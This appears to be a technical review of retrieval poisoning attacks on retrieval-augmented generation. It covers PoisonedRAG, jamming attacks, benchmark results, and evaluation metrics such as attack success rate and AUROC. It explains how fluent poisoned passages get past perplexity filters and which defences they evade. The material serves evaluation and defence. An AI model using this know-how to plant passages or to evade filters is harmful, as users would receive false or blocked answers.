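# Testing Whether Poisoning Attacks Evade the Defences of Retrieval-Augmented Generation

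## What is retrieval poisoning, and when is an attack evasive?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that the system fetches when the question arrives. The documents come from a collection such as Wikipedia, a news archive, the open web or a company's own files. Operators can update the collection without retraining the model, and relevant text in the model's input reduces invented answers. However, anyone who can add text to the collection can influence the system's answers. In a retrieval poisoning attack, the attacker plants passages in the collection to make the system answer wrongly, without needing to alter the model or the user's question.

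Research on the problem has grown quickly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, selected 135 studies published up to April 2026. Of these, 64 mainly propose attacks, 42 of which begin by planting content before retrieval. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that many recent attacks are designed to be stealthy. But "stealthy" and "evasive" cover at least three properties, and a test of one may reveal little about the others.

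### From question to answer

Take the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the running example of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. Before anyone asks it, the system has cut its collection into passages and run each one through an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding too. Texts on similar matters get similar embeddings, so the retriever can score each passage by comparing its numbers with the question's:

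S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ))

Here Q is the question, Tᵢ is the i-th passage, and f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes the same model). Sim measures closeness, for example by cosine similarity or the dot product. The retriever ranks the passages by this score and passes the k highest, called the top-k, to the generator. In the standard set-up of Zou and colleagues, k is 5 and the collection for one benchmark, Natural Questions, holds 2,681,468 passages. The generator is a language model that receives a fixed instruction, the five passages and the question, and writes an answer. If the passages are accurate, the answer will be Sam Altman.

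The score measures how close a passage is to the question, not whether the passage is true. A standard retriever scores each passage separately, so five passages that contradict one another can all rank highly.

### What a poisoned passage has to do

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a poisoned passage. The retrieval condition requires it to be among the top-k passages retrieved for the target question. The generation condition requires it to lead the generator to the attacker's target answer, such as "Tim Cook", when it is the only passage in the context.

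Comparing PoisonedRAG with simpler attacks shows why meeting one condition is not enough. Each attack planted five passages per question and the retriever returned five, so the poison fraction could range from zero to the whole context. On Natural Questions, passages that merely repeated the question filled every slot, but their attack success rate (ASR), the share of target questions that get the target answer, was 3%. Passages that told the false story but weren't designed to be retrieved filled only 48% of the slots and reached an ASR of 69%. PoisonedRAG, which is designed to meet both conditions, filled 96% and reached 97%. However, passages sometimes meet the retrieval condition without being designed to. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article, the false stories alone filled 99% of the slots and reached an ASR of 100%.

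An attack can succeed without meeting the generation condition. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, built a probe in which the target answer appears only when the generator combines a planted passage with a genuine one from the collection. A check that runs the generator on one passage at a time could miss such an attack.

An attack must get its passage retrieved and then influence the answer, so a defence can work by preventing either. Rewording the question before the search targets retrieval, because the attacker wrote the passage to match a different wording. When Zou and colleagues tried this on Natural Questions, the poison fraction fell from 96% to 83% and the attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 87%, so the defence reduced retrieval as intended, but only modestly. A defence that targets influence lets the passage into the context but tries to stop it from determining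 the answer.

### PoisonedRAG as the reference case

Most later tests include PoisonedRAG in some form, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, treats it as the authoritative paper. Zou and colleagues published it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, but the experiments use older models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. The team drew 100 target questions from each of three benchmarks and planted five passages per question. Without access to the retriever, the attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) between 88% and 99% across all the models and benchmarks. The team counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained the target string. When they read the Natural Questions answers themselves, their figures were within eight percentage points of that count.

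These numbers do not carry over directly to newer models. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the same attack with GPT-4o-mini as the generator and got 62% on Natural Questions and 81% on HotpotQA. They attributed the gap to the change of model from PaLM 2, which Google had by then withdrawn. But they had also changed the target questions, the similarity measure and the scoring method, so the model is probably not the whole explanation. All ten generators they compared were vulnerable, though Claude was much less so than the rest.

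The original figures also come from planting five passages per question when only five are retrieved. At a poison fraction of 96%, the generator receives almost no correct text. Dahal and Xiong isolated this effect on Llama-3-8B. With one poisoned passage per question, 60 of 100 HotpotQA answers contained the target, and with five, 96 did. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the number of planted passages.

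### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning in general under much the same headings.

The goal of PoisonedRAG is to make the system give a specific false answer to a specific question. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from attacks that make the system refuse, for example by replying that it does not know. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming and the planted texts blocker documents. A narrower variant causes refusals only when the question contains a trigger, such as a company's name. The goal matters for testing because a defence can work well against one kind of attack and poorly against another. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the defence InstructRAG, which has the generator reason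 about which passages to trust, cut the success rate of one jamming attack on Natural Questions from 87% to zero, but cut PoisonedRAG's only from 62% to 57%.

The PoisonedRAG attacker knows the target question but cannot read the collection or query the generator. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot query the retriever either. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when an operator uses a public retriever. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes similar assumptions as common, with the attacker able to write to part of the collection but having no control over what users ask and limited access to the models. The most questionable assumption is that the attacker knows the exact question. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 attack studies instead target unknown future questions or unknown records in the collection, whereas only 2 of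 56 defence studies address such targets.

The budget is the number of passages the attacker can plant or, better, the share of the top-k they occupy. Researchers disagree about what budget is realistic. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker has full knowledge of the system and the collection but controls only a minority of the retrieved passages, arguing that planting and maintaining a majority costs too much in a collection like the web. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues also consider planting several documents insufficiently stealthy, and they design an attack that plants only one. PoisonedRAG's default budget is at the other extreme, which may be right for a small private collection with a malicious insider.

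Budget affects detection as well as success, and a larger budget can make an attack harder to detect. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that uses retrieval scores. It intercepted 59 of 60 target answers when the context held one poisoned passage, but none when it held five. A single poisoned passage stands out because the other four are ordinary, and that contrast disappears when all five are poisoned.

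### Where a defence can act

Surveys divide the pipeline somewhat differently. Xu and colleagues group defences into layers that match the points of attack, while *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses the stages of retrieval, reranking, generation and traceback. For poisoning, five positions in the pipeline are enough.

| Position | Material the defence works on | Examples |
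|---|---|---|
| At ingestion | Each document and its origin, before any question | Provenance records; a perplexity filter over the whole collection |
| In the retriever | The question and the similarity scores | Rewording the question; masking parts of a passage to test its score |
| On the retrieved set | The top-k passages, side by side | TrustRAG and GRADA, which look for clusters or weak links among passages |
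| During generation | The passages and the generator's behaviour | RobustRAG, which processes passages separately and combines the results; filters on the model's attention |
| After the answer | The answer and the passages behind it | Traceback to the responsible passage, then removal |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The table lists it at ingestion, but an operator can also apply it to the retrieved passages.

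Defences that act later have more information but less time to stop a false answer. At ingestion, the defender must judge each passage on its own, among millions of others, without knowing which question it targets. After retrieval, the defender has the question and a handful of rival passages to compare. Once the system has answered, the defender can also trace which passage produced the answer, and *Needle-in-RAG* traces it to the characters responsible. By then, the user may already have read the false answer, so the benefit goes to later users.

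Defence research has focused on the later stages of the pipeline. Xu and colleagues count 42 attacks that start before retrieval, but only four defences that work mainly on the integrity of the collection. Another 12 defences work at retrieval and 21 after it, and the remaining 19 control access to confidential material. Xu and colleagues also note that many of the later defences assume poisoned text looks abnormal or can be cleanly separated from good text, an assumption that fluent poisoned passages weaken.

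### Three meanings of "evasive"

The weakest sense of evasion is *filter evasion*, in which a poisoned passage gets past a particular detector at a particular threshold. It is naturally measured by the miss rate, the share of poisoned passages that pass. The miss rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of clean passages that the detector flags, because a detector that flags nothing misses every poisoned passage, however good or bad the attack is.

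An attack achieves *end-to-end evasion* if the system still gives the target answer with the defence switched on. This is measured by the attack success rate (ASR) under that defence. A defence may stop the attack without flagging any passage, for instance by keeping one passage from outweighing the rest. A filter may catch four out of five poisoned passages and still fail if the fifth is enough to produce the target answer.

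In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG evades a perplexity filter but not TrustRAG. The test uses 100 target questions from Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator. With no defence, the system gives the attacker's answer to about 62 of them. With a perplexity filter it still does so for about 60, so the filter can hardly have removed the passages that matter. The filter scores each text alone, so it does not distinguish a fluent paragraph about Tim Cook's new job from an ordinary one. With TrustRAG and the same poisoned passages, the attacker's answer appears for only about 5 questions. TrustRAG filters the retrieved passages by how they group together and then resolves conflicts in what remains, and neither step depends on a passage being badly written. Someone who had tested only the perplexity filter could truthfully call the attack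 evasive, but an operator running TrustRAG would have little reason to worry about it, at least until an attacker wrote passages designed to evade TrustRAG.

In both of these senses, an attack is evasive only relative to a particular defence, so a claim of evasiveness is incomplete unless it names the defence.

*Indistinguishability* is the much stronger claim that no detector could tell a poisoned retrieval from a clean one. Choudhary and colleagues define stealth this way, using a game in which a defender receives a clean and a poisoned set of passages for the same question and must identify the poisoned one. An attack is perfectly stealthy if no efficient defender does better than random guessing. They argue that existing attacks fall well short of this because the generator's attention concentrates on the poisoned passages as it writes the false answer, and a detector can measure that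 concentration even if the passages pass a perplexity filter.

A single detector that reliably beats chance refutes the claim that poisoned passages are indistinguishable from clean ones, but no number of failed detectors proves it, because the next one may use a signal that nobody has tried. An indistinguishable attack is also not necessarily effective, since the easiest passage to hide is one that has no influence on the answer.

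## How is a standard evasion test run, and what has it found?

In most evasion tests, the tester chooses a set of questions, plants poisoned passages for them, and compares the system's answers with and without a defence. The results are hard to compare when each team tests its own method on its own questions, so Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, RAG Security Bench (RSB). Released in May 2025, it covers 13 attacks and seven defences, all tested using the same procedure.

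Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) built an earlier security benchmark for RAG, *SafeRAG*, and wrote most of its test data by hand. The data covers four kinds of harmful text, including contradictory passages and soft advertising. In tests on 14 RAG components, even the most obvious attack easily got past retrievers, filters and advanced language models. RSB is the better guide to whether a given attack evades a given defence, because it tests published attack methods rather than kinds of harmful text.

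### The procedure

RSB's standard setting uses 100 target questions for each category of attack. For attacks that aim at a false answer, each question comes with a target answer. The attack method generates passages, and the RSB team adds them to the collection. Contriever, an open retriever from Meta, scores the passages against each question and passes the top five to GPT-4o-mini, which writes the answer. The team runs each experiment five times.

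To test a defence, the team switches it on and asks the same questions again. The retriever, generator and attack also stay the same, so a change in the results is probably due to the defence. This is a static test because nobody rewrites the poisoned passages after seeing what the defence does.

A careful tester also needs to run the system without any poison, once with the defence off and once with it on. The first run shows how often the system gives the attacker's target answer on its own, and the second shows how much the defence harms performance when there is no attack.

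### Scoring the answers

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of questions that get the attacker's target answer. If the attacker wants a refusal, a refusal counts as the target answer, so an ASR of 0.80 can mean either 80 false answers in 100 questions or 80 refusals. Users notice refusals much more easily.

Answer accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly. It need not rise by as much as the ASR falls, because the system can also refuse or give a different wrong answer. If a defence discards every retrieved passage, the ASR drops to almost nothing, but the generator has to answer from memory, and accuracy falls on questions that required the documents. An operator would also want to see accuracy on unattacked questions, since those make up nearly all the traffic.

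How a tester recognises the target answer can also favour some defences over others. Under the string-matching rule that Zou and colleagues used, "One source names Tim Cook, but the others name Sam Altman" counts as a successful attack because it contains the target answer, Tim Cook, even though it also tells the user the correct answer and that the sources disagree. Defences that make the generator discuss disagreements between passages are the most likely to score worse under this rule.

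Retrieval F1 measures whether the poisoned passages reached the top-k in the first place. If the attacker plants n passages for a question and r of them appear among the k retrieved, precision is r/k and recall is r/n. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2r / (k + n)

When an attacker plants five passages and the system retrieves five, precision, recall and F1 all equal the poison fraction. With other budgets, F1 is easy to misread. In a top-5 system, an attacker who plants one passage and gets it retrieved every time scores only 2/6, or 0.33, which is the highest F1 possible with one passage. F1 therefore can't rank the one-passage attack of Chang and colleagues against PoisonedRAG.

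### What RSB found on Natural Questions

The table gives the results for the black-box version of PoisonedRAG.

| Defence | What it changes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.62 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 0.62 |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text that a language model finds improbable | 0.60 |
| InstructRAG | Has the generator reason about the passages before answering | 0.57 |
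| RobustRAG | Processes passages separately and combines the results | 0.31 |
| TrustRAG | Filters passages by how they group, then resolves conflicts | 0.05 |

With only 100 questions, small gaps in this table are weak evidence of a real difference. For 62 successes in 100, a conventional 95% interval is about 52 to 71. If the five runs used the same questions, repeating them averages out randomness in the generator's answers but not luck in the choice of questions. Comparing two defences on the same questions is more precise than comparing them on different ones, but how much more depends on how many individual answers changed, which the totals do not show. A two-point gap could come from two questions that changed in the same direction, or from twelve that changed one way and ten that changed the other.

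It would therefore be a mistake to rank the perplexity filter above paraphrasing, or to read much into InstructRAG's five points. But the interval is roughly 23 to 41 for RobustRAG and 2 to 11 for TrustRAG, so the gap between them is well outside the noise, as is the gap between either of them and no defence.

Zou and colleagues concluded that the defences they tried were insufficient against PoisonedRAG. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about newer defences and say that even TrustRAG protects only partly. The table gives their conclusion little support, because TrustRAG removed more than nine-tenths of the attack's successes, although five false answers in 100 would still be too many for a system that gives medical advice. Their conclusion covers 13 attacks and several datasets, so one low figure does not refute it, but it does not mean that all seven defences fail to a similar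 degree.

The same results look different when a tester reports what fraction of an attack's success survives. *InceptionRAG* (2026), which introduces a new attack and tests it against five filters on the retrieved passages, uses a measure of this kind called the bypass rate: among attacks that succeed, the fraction that still succeed once the filters are on. Dividing the defended ASR by the undefended one gives an approximation for RSB. PoisonedRAG keeps about 97% of its successes under the perplexity filter, 50% under RobustRAG and 8% under TrustRAG. (The approximation assumes that a defence never causes a false answer on a question where the attack had failed.)

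The bypass rate separates an attack's ability to evade a defence from its raw strength, but it can make a weak attack look strong. An attack that fools the undefended system on 10 questions in 100 and the defended system on 9 has a bypass rate of 90%. An attack that drops from 90 to 45 has a bypass rate of only 50%, but it still produces five times as many false answers against the defended system. An operator who cares about harm needs the attack success rate (ASR) against the defended system, while the bypass rate is mostly useful for judging whether the filter detects the attack.

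### Refusals are easier to stop than false answers

Two of the defences in RSB, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, were designed for imperfect retrieval in general, where many passages are irrelevant or out of date, and neither tries to recognise an attacker.

InstructRAG starts from example questions with known answers. A language model explains how the retrieved documents support each answer and which documents don't help. These explanations serve as demonstrations in the generator's input or as training data. For a new question, the generator writes a similar explanation before answering.

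AstuteRAG first has the generator write extra passages on the subject from what it learned in training. The generator then compares these with the retrieved passages, groups those that agree, leaves out what looks irrelevant, and answers from the group it rates most reliable.

Both worked far better against attacks that cause refusals than against attacks that plant false answers. The clearest case is InstructRAG, which eliminated one jamming attack that had worked on 87 questions in 100 but hardly touched PoisonedRAG. (Zero successes in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

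The likely reason is that blocker documents, unlike PoisonedRAG passages, offer no rival answer. Once the generator has to explain which passages help with the question, any genuine passage in the context is more useful than one that supports nothing. Under AstuteRAG, notes the generator writes from memory can supply an answer even if no genuine passage is left. A PoisonedRAG passage gives its answer in fluent prose with supporting detail, so reasoning about which passages support an answer may lead the generator to choose it, particularly when several planted passages agree. AstuteRAG's notes can contradict those passages, but RAG exists largely because the model's memory may lack the answer or be out of date, so a generator that always preferred its own notes would make retrieval pointless.

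This explanation is an inference from how the defences work. The attacks also differ in other ways, such as how their passages get retrieved, and RSB was not designed to separate the effect of the attacker's goal from the effects of those differences. Whatever the cause, averaging over attacks would hide the difference in results. InstructRAG's two results combined give a fall of about 60% in successful attacks, which matches neither result.

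### What a filter catches and what it flags by mistake

A filter's miss rate is the share of poisoned passages it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean passages it removes. The attack success rate (ASR) under the filter does not measure either.

Even a fairly low miss rate can leave a high ASR. Suppose a filter misses 20% of poisoned passages and all five passages planted for a question are retrieved. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the filter would have to miss only about 1% of passages. The misses are unlikely to be independent, though, because passages from the same attack tend to resemble one another. A filter may then catch all five or none, which lowers the chance that at least one gets through but raises the chance that all five do.

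Most detectors give each passage a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. Moving the threshold trades one error rate against the other. The threshold actually in use, together with the miss rate and false-positive rate it yields, is the detector's operating point. To avoid choosing one, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of poisoned passages caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It has a simple interpretation:

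AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of a randomly chosen poisoned passage and s₋ is the score of a randomly chosen clean one. The value is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in use. Suppose detector A scores 95% of poisoned passages above every clean passage and the other 5% below every clean passage, while detector B scores every poisoned passage above 95% of clean passages and below the other 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. If each threshold is set to flag 1% of clean passages, detector A misses 5% of the poisoned passages, but detector B misses all of them because the only passages above its threshold are clean. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper on defences that act at query time, takes its title from the difference between ranking passages, which the AUROC measures, and deciding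 which to remove, which an operator has to do.

### Screening the collection or only the top-k

Even a good operating point can be useless if poisoned passages are rare enough. Suppose an attacker adds five poisoned passages to the 2,681,468 in the Natural Questions collection, and the operator screens them all with a detector that catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of clean passages, or about 26,800. A person reviewing the flagged passages in random order would expect to read thousands before finding the first poisoned one.

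The general relation is Bayes' rule. If π is the share of screened passages that are poisoned, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of flagged passages that really are poisoned is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

When π is tiny, false positives make up most of the denominator, and improving m makes almost no difference. The table applies the formula to four situations, each with a detector that misses nothing and has a 1% false-positive rate.

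| Passages screened | Poisoned | Clean | Clean passages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection, one target question | 5 | 2,681,468 | 26,815 | 0.02% |
| Whole collection, 100 target questions | 500 | 2,681,468 | 26,815 | 1.8% |
| Top-5 for 10,000 questions, 10 of them attacked | 50 | 49,950 | 500 | 9% |
| Top-5 for one attacked question, one passage poisoned | 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 96% |

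Screening only the retrieved passages helps because the retriever has already narrowed millions of candidates to five. But once the operator counts all the questions that nobody attacked, as in the third row, ten out of eleven flags are still false alarms.

Those false alarms do less harm than the ones at ingestion. With a 1% false-positive rate, about one ordinary question in 20 loses at least one of its five passages (again if the errors are independent), and the remaining passages will often be enough to answer it. Flagging a passage at ingestion removes it from every future answer or sends it to a human reviewer. A system that refused to answer whenever it flagged a passage would reject about one ordinary question in 20, and an attacker who wanted to cause refusals would only need to plant something suspicious.

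Benchmarks resemble the last row of the table because the tester attacks every target question. If a paper reports that 96% of its detector's flags were correct, that figure reflects the mix of passages in the test as much as the quality of the detector. Overall detection accuracy is misleading when poisoned passages are rare. On the full collection, a detector that never flags anything is right about more than 99.999% of passages. Miss rates and false-positive rates don't depend on the mix in this way, so they are more useful for estimating how a detector will perform in deployment.

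A detector's false-positive rate depends on which clean passages the tester used. The clean passages among the top five retrieved are all close to the question, and some will contradict each other or repeat the question's wording, so a detector may flag them more often than passages drawn at random. A rate measured on one group is therefore weak evidence about the other. Very low rates are also hard to establish. A detector would need a false-positive rate of roughly two in a million to raise only about five false alarms over the whole Natural Questions collection. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take around 1.5 million clean test passages with no false alarms.

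### Fixed attacks and attackers who respond

RSB is well suited to comparing defences against the same attacks. TrustRAG does much better than a perplexity filter against black-box PoisonedRAG, and one team tested both under the same conditions. An operator who expects attackers to reuse published methods unchanged, as many probably will, can learn a lot from such a comparison.

A static test cannot show how a defence would do against an attacker who knows about it and writes new passages to evade it. If an attack already defeats a defence in the test, an informed attacker with the same resources can do at least as well by reusing that attack. So, sampling error aside, a better-informed attacker could achieve an ASR of at least 0.60 against the perplexity filter in that set-up. TrustRAG's 0.05 is also a minimum, but it is so low that it gives almost no indication of how high the ASR could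 go. The defences might also rank differently against an informed attacker, because the one with the best static score may rely on a feature of the poisoned passages that is easy to change.

The highest ASR across a benchmark's attacks is a better measure of security than the average, because an attacker who can choose among 13 methods has no reason to pick an average one.

The order in which the attack and the defence were developed also matters. TrustRAG appeared after PoisonedRAG, so it could be designed with that attack in mind, whereas PoisonedRAG could not have been designed to evade TrustRAG. Papers that introduce attacks often test a newer attack against older defences. *InceptionRAG* compares its new attack with three older ones, including PoisonedRAG, and tests it against filters designed before it existed. Either arrangement can favour the newer method, even when the reported numbers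 are accurate.

Rerankers are an example of the back-and-forth between attacks and defences. A reranker reorders the retrieved passages so that only the most relevant reach the generator. Operators add one to improve answers, but *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* found that it also greatly weakened earlier poisoning attacks. A static test would have ended with that result, and the reranker would have seemed a good defence. The paper goes on to propose a stronger attack for systems that have a reranker, arguing that the earlier attacks no longer adequately tested their safety.

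## Do poisoned passages get past perplexity filters?

Fluent poisoned passages usually get past perplexity filters, though garbled ones are often caught. Researchers first used these filters to detect malicious prompts and later adapted them to RAG. Results vary widely between tests. Detection is near-perfect in some, while in others poisoned passages look less suspicious than clean ones.

### How the filter scores a passage

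A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how little probability the model gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here x is a passage of n tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the i-th token given the tokens before it. Some filters use the average negative log-probability without the exponential, which ranks passages in the same order.

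With one token per word, a model might give the words in "Tim Cook runs Apple" probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. (These are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. If "OpenAI" replaces "Apple" and the model gives it a probability of only 1/1,024, the perplexity rises to 16.

A false statement can therefore raise perplexity if the model has learned the true one, but the effect is much smaller in a passage of realistic length. Making the same substitution once in a 40-token passage with a perplexity of 4 raises the perplexity only to about 4.6. Later mentions of OpenAI will probably add even less, since the two names already appear together earlier in the passage.

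### Setting a threshold from clean text

An operator can set the filter's threshold without any examples of poison by scoring a sample of clean passages and choosing a perplexity that few of them exceed. Kumar and Sahaym, in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, used the 99th percentile of at most 200 clean passages, which should give a false-positive rate of about 1%. In a sample of 200, the 99th percentile is roughly the second-highest score, so one or two unusual passages can move the threshold a long way. They measured a false-positive rate of 0.3% across four collections, so the filter flagged fewer clean passages than they had intended and probably missed more poison too.

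Clean text can include passages with very high perplexity. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), which tests a fluent attack called DEJA, reports a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1 for 495 clean passages from Natural Questions. Since perplexity can't be lower than 1, at least one of these passages must have scored above 390. The poisoned passages had a mean of 12.2 and a standard deviation of only 2.1. A threshold high enough to keep almost all the clean passages would probably be far above the poisoned passages' scores.

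### Why garbled passages are easier to catch

In the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, the attacker uses the retriever's parameters to search for tokens that bring the passage closer to the target question. This gradient search optimises for similarity, not readability, so it tends to produce strings of unrelated words. A language model assigns a low probability to nearly every token in such a string. If each token had a probability of 1/1,024, the string's perplexity would be 1,024.

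The black-box version contains no such string. Each passage is the target question followed by a short false story that GPT-4 wrote. A language model generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, and another language model will usually assign those tokens high probability too, whether or not the story is true.

*CPA-RAG* (2025) introduces another attack that uses fluent text and compares it with PoisonedRAG. White-box PoisonedRAG passages often had a perplexity above 100, and removing those with high perplexity cut the attack success rate (ASR) below 10% on every model tested. The same filter changed the fluent attack's results by no more than five percentage points.

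However, Zou and colleagues found white-box passages only slightly easier to detect than black-box ones. One possible reason is that only the start of a white-box passage is garbled, and the rest is the same kind of fluent text as in a black-box passage. Suppose 10 tokens each have a probability of 1/1,024 and the next 30 each have a probability of 1/4. The perplexity of the whole passage is then 16, which might stand out in some collections but not others. Gradient search also doesn't have to produce improbable text. Joint-GCG, another attack that uses gradients, reportedly stayed effective when its passages were constrained to normal perplexity.

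### What the tests found

Zou and colleagues computed the perplexity of every clean text in the collection and all of their poisoned passages. The poisoned passages did not have higher perplexity than the clean texts, so a threshold low enough to catch most of them also flagged a large fraction of the clean texts. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which used Llama 2 to compute perplexity, the filter barely changed the attack success rate.

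Two other attack papers give comparable figures. *ADMIT* (2025) attacks RAG fact-checking systems, and its test mixed each poisoned passage with the nine most relevant clean ones. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) attacks systems that turn their documents into a graph of linked facts before answering questions. The table compares these results with those of Kumar and Sahaym, who scored the passages with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. An AUROC below 0.5 means poisoned passages tend to have lower perplexity than clean ones.

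| Test | Poisoned passages | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Sahaym | PoisonedRAG's own, Natural Questions | 0.773 |
| Kumar and Sahaym | The same, without the question at the front | 0.729 |
| Kumar and Sahaym | Rebuilt from a template, medical | 0.993 |
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | DEJA, Natural Questions | 0.548 |
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | DEJA, HotpotQA | 0.760 |
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | DEJA, FiQA (financial text) | 0.197 |
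| *GraphRAG under Fire* | Written by GPT-4o | 0.53 |
| *GraphRAG under Fire* | Written by Llama | 0.68 |
| *ADMIT* | Fact-checking claims | 0.23 |

At the threshold that Kumar and Sahaym set from clean text, the filter missed every PoisonedRAG passage, whether or not the passage began with the question, even though the 0.773 suggests a moderately useful filter. The poisoned passages scored above most clean passages but below the few highest-scoring ones, which had set the threshold.

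Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the filter still missed 81% of the passages that included the question and 87% of those that didn't. The test used only 40 questions, so the filter might catch a few passages at the original threshold in a larger test, but probably not many.

The medical result is the best case for the filter. It missed only 6% of the poisoned passages and flagged no clean ones.

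But the poisoned medical passages were unusually awkward because Kumar and Sahaym built them by filling in fixed templates, whereas GPT-4 had written the Natural Questions passages. They conclude that perplexity can be used to detect their own template text but not PoisonedRAG's original text.

Templates can't be the whole explanation, because the same team also used them for financial and legal collections. The filter missed 55% of the legal poison and all of the financial poison. Allowing 5% false positives reduced the legal figure to 39% but left the financial one at 100%. Financial documents are full of figures and abbreviations that GPT-2 may predict poorly. If so, even stilted poison would not have unusually high perplexity by comparison.

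### When poison is more fluent than the clean text

DEJA's results on FiQA also suggest that financial text is hard for language models to predict. The clean passages had a mean perplexity of 20.1, compared with 11.4 for the poisoned ones, and a filter that flags high perplexity missed every poisoned passage. The threshold in the ADMIT test similarly flagged over 60% of the clean passages and missed more than 80% of the poisoned ones.

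An AUROC far below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the filter to flag low perplexity would raise the AUROC on FiQA from 0.197 to 0.803. But the operator would have to know the right direction before seeing any attack, and the direction depends on the collection. On HotpotQA, reversing the filter would lower the AUROC against the same attack from 0.760 to 0.240. A reversed filter also removes the best-written clean passages, which *Beyond Explicit Refusals* describes as the most reliable ones.

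Mean perplexity is a poor guide to whether poisoned passages tend to score higher or lower than clean ones. On HotpotQA, the clean passages had a slightly higher mean than the poisoned ones (13.3 against 13.1), but a random poisoned passage scored higher than a random clean one about 76% of the time. This is probably because a few clean passages with very high perplexity raised the clean mean, while most clean passages scored lower than the poisoned ones.

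### Why the results differ

The model that writes the poisoned passages makes some difference to how easily they are detected. *GraphRAG under Fire* scored passages for the same attack in the same way and found that those written by Llama were easier to detect than those written by GPT-4o. Even so, catching 80% of the Llama passages meant wrongly flagging 60% of the clean text.

The clean text matters at least as much, since the AUROC for DEJA ranged from 0.197 to 0.760 across three collections. The clean passages also differ between studies. Zou and colleagues used the whole collection, while Kumar and Sahaym, like ADMIT, used passages that the retriever had returned for the same questions.

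Neither factor fully explains the disagreement over PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. Kumar and Sahaym used the poisoned passages that Zou and colleagues had released, yet they found that poison tends to have higher perplexity, while Zou and colleagues found that it doesn't. The two studies used different clean passages and, almost certainly, different scoring models. Zou and colleagues name cl100k_base, from OpenAI's tiktoken library, as the model they used to calculate perplexity. But cl100k_base is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear which model produced their scores. *GraphRAG under Fire* followed the same procedure and also names cl100k_base.

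Passage length may also have contributed. PoisonedRAG's passages have a median of 36 words, against 81 for the clean passages in Kumar and Sahaym's collection. Language models predict the start of a text less well because there is little preceding text to base predictions on, so short passages tend to have higher perplexity whoever wrote them. Separating these explanations would require scoring the same poisoned passages with several models and comparing them against both sets of clean text.

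A perplexity filter with a tolerable false-positive rate catches few of PoisonedRAG's original passages, whether the AUROC against them is 0.77 or well below 0.5.

### Comparing the parts of a passage

A filter that averages perplexity over a whole passage can miss a garbled string surrounded by fluent text. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes RAGuard, a filter that scores the front and back of each passage separately. It assumes that clean passages are about equally fluent throughout, while the perplexity of poisoned ones often changes sharply between parts.

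The passage with 10 garbled tokens and 30 fluent ones has a perplexity of 16 as a whole, but if RAGuard splits it in half, the front scores 64 and the back scores 4. RAGuard compares the gap between the two scores with the gaps in a sample of clean passages, and flags the passage if its gap is unusual. Since the clean gaps may not follow a bell curve, RAGuard takes its cut-offs directly from the sample.

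A passage that is garbled throughout has two high scores, perhaps with only a small gap between them, so RAGuard also flags any passage whose higher score is unusually large. A further check removes passages suspiciously similar to the question.

In Kumar and Sahaym's re-implementation, RAGuard missed 19% of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions, while the ordinary perplexity filter missed all of them. Most of RAGuard's advantage disappeared when Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the front of each passage. On the medical collection, RAGuard missed none of the passages.

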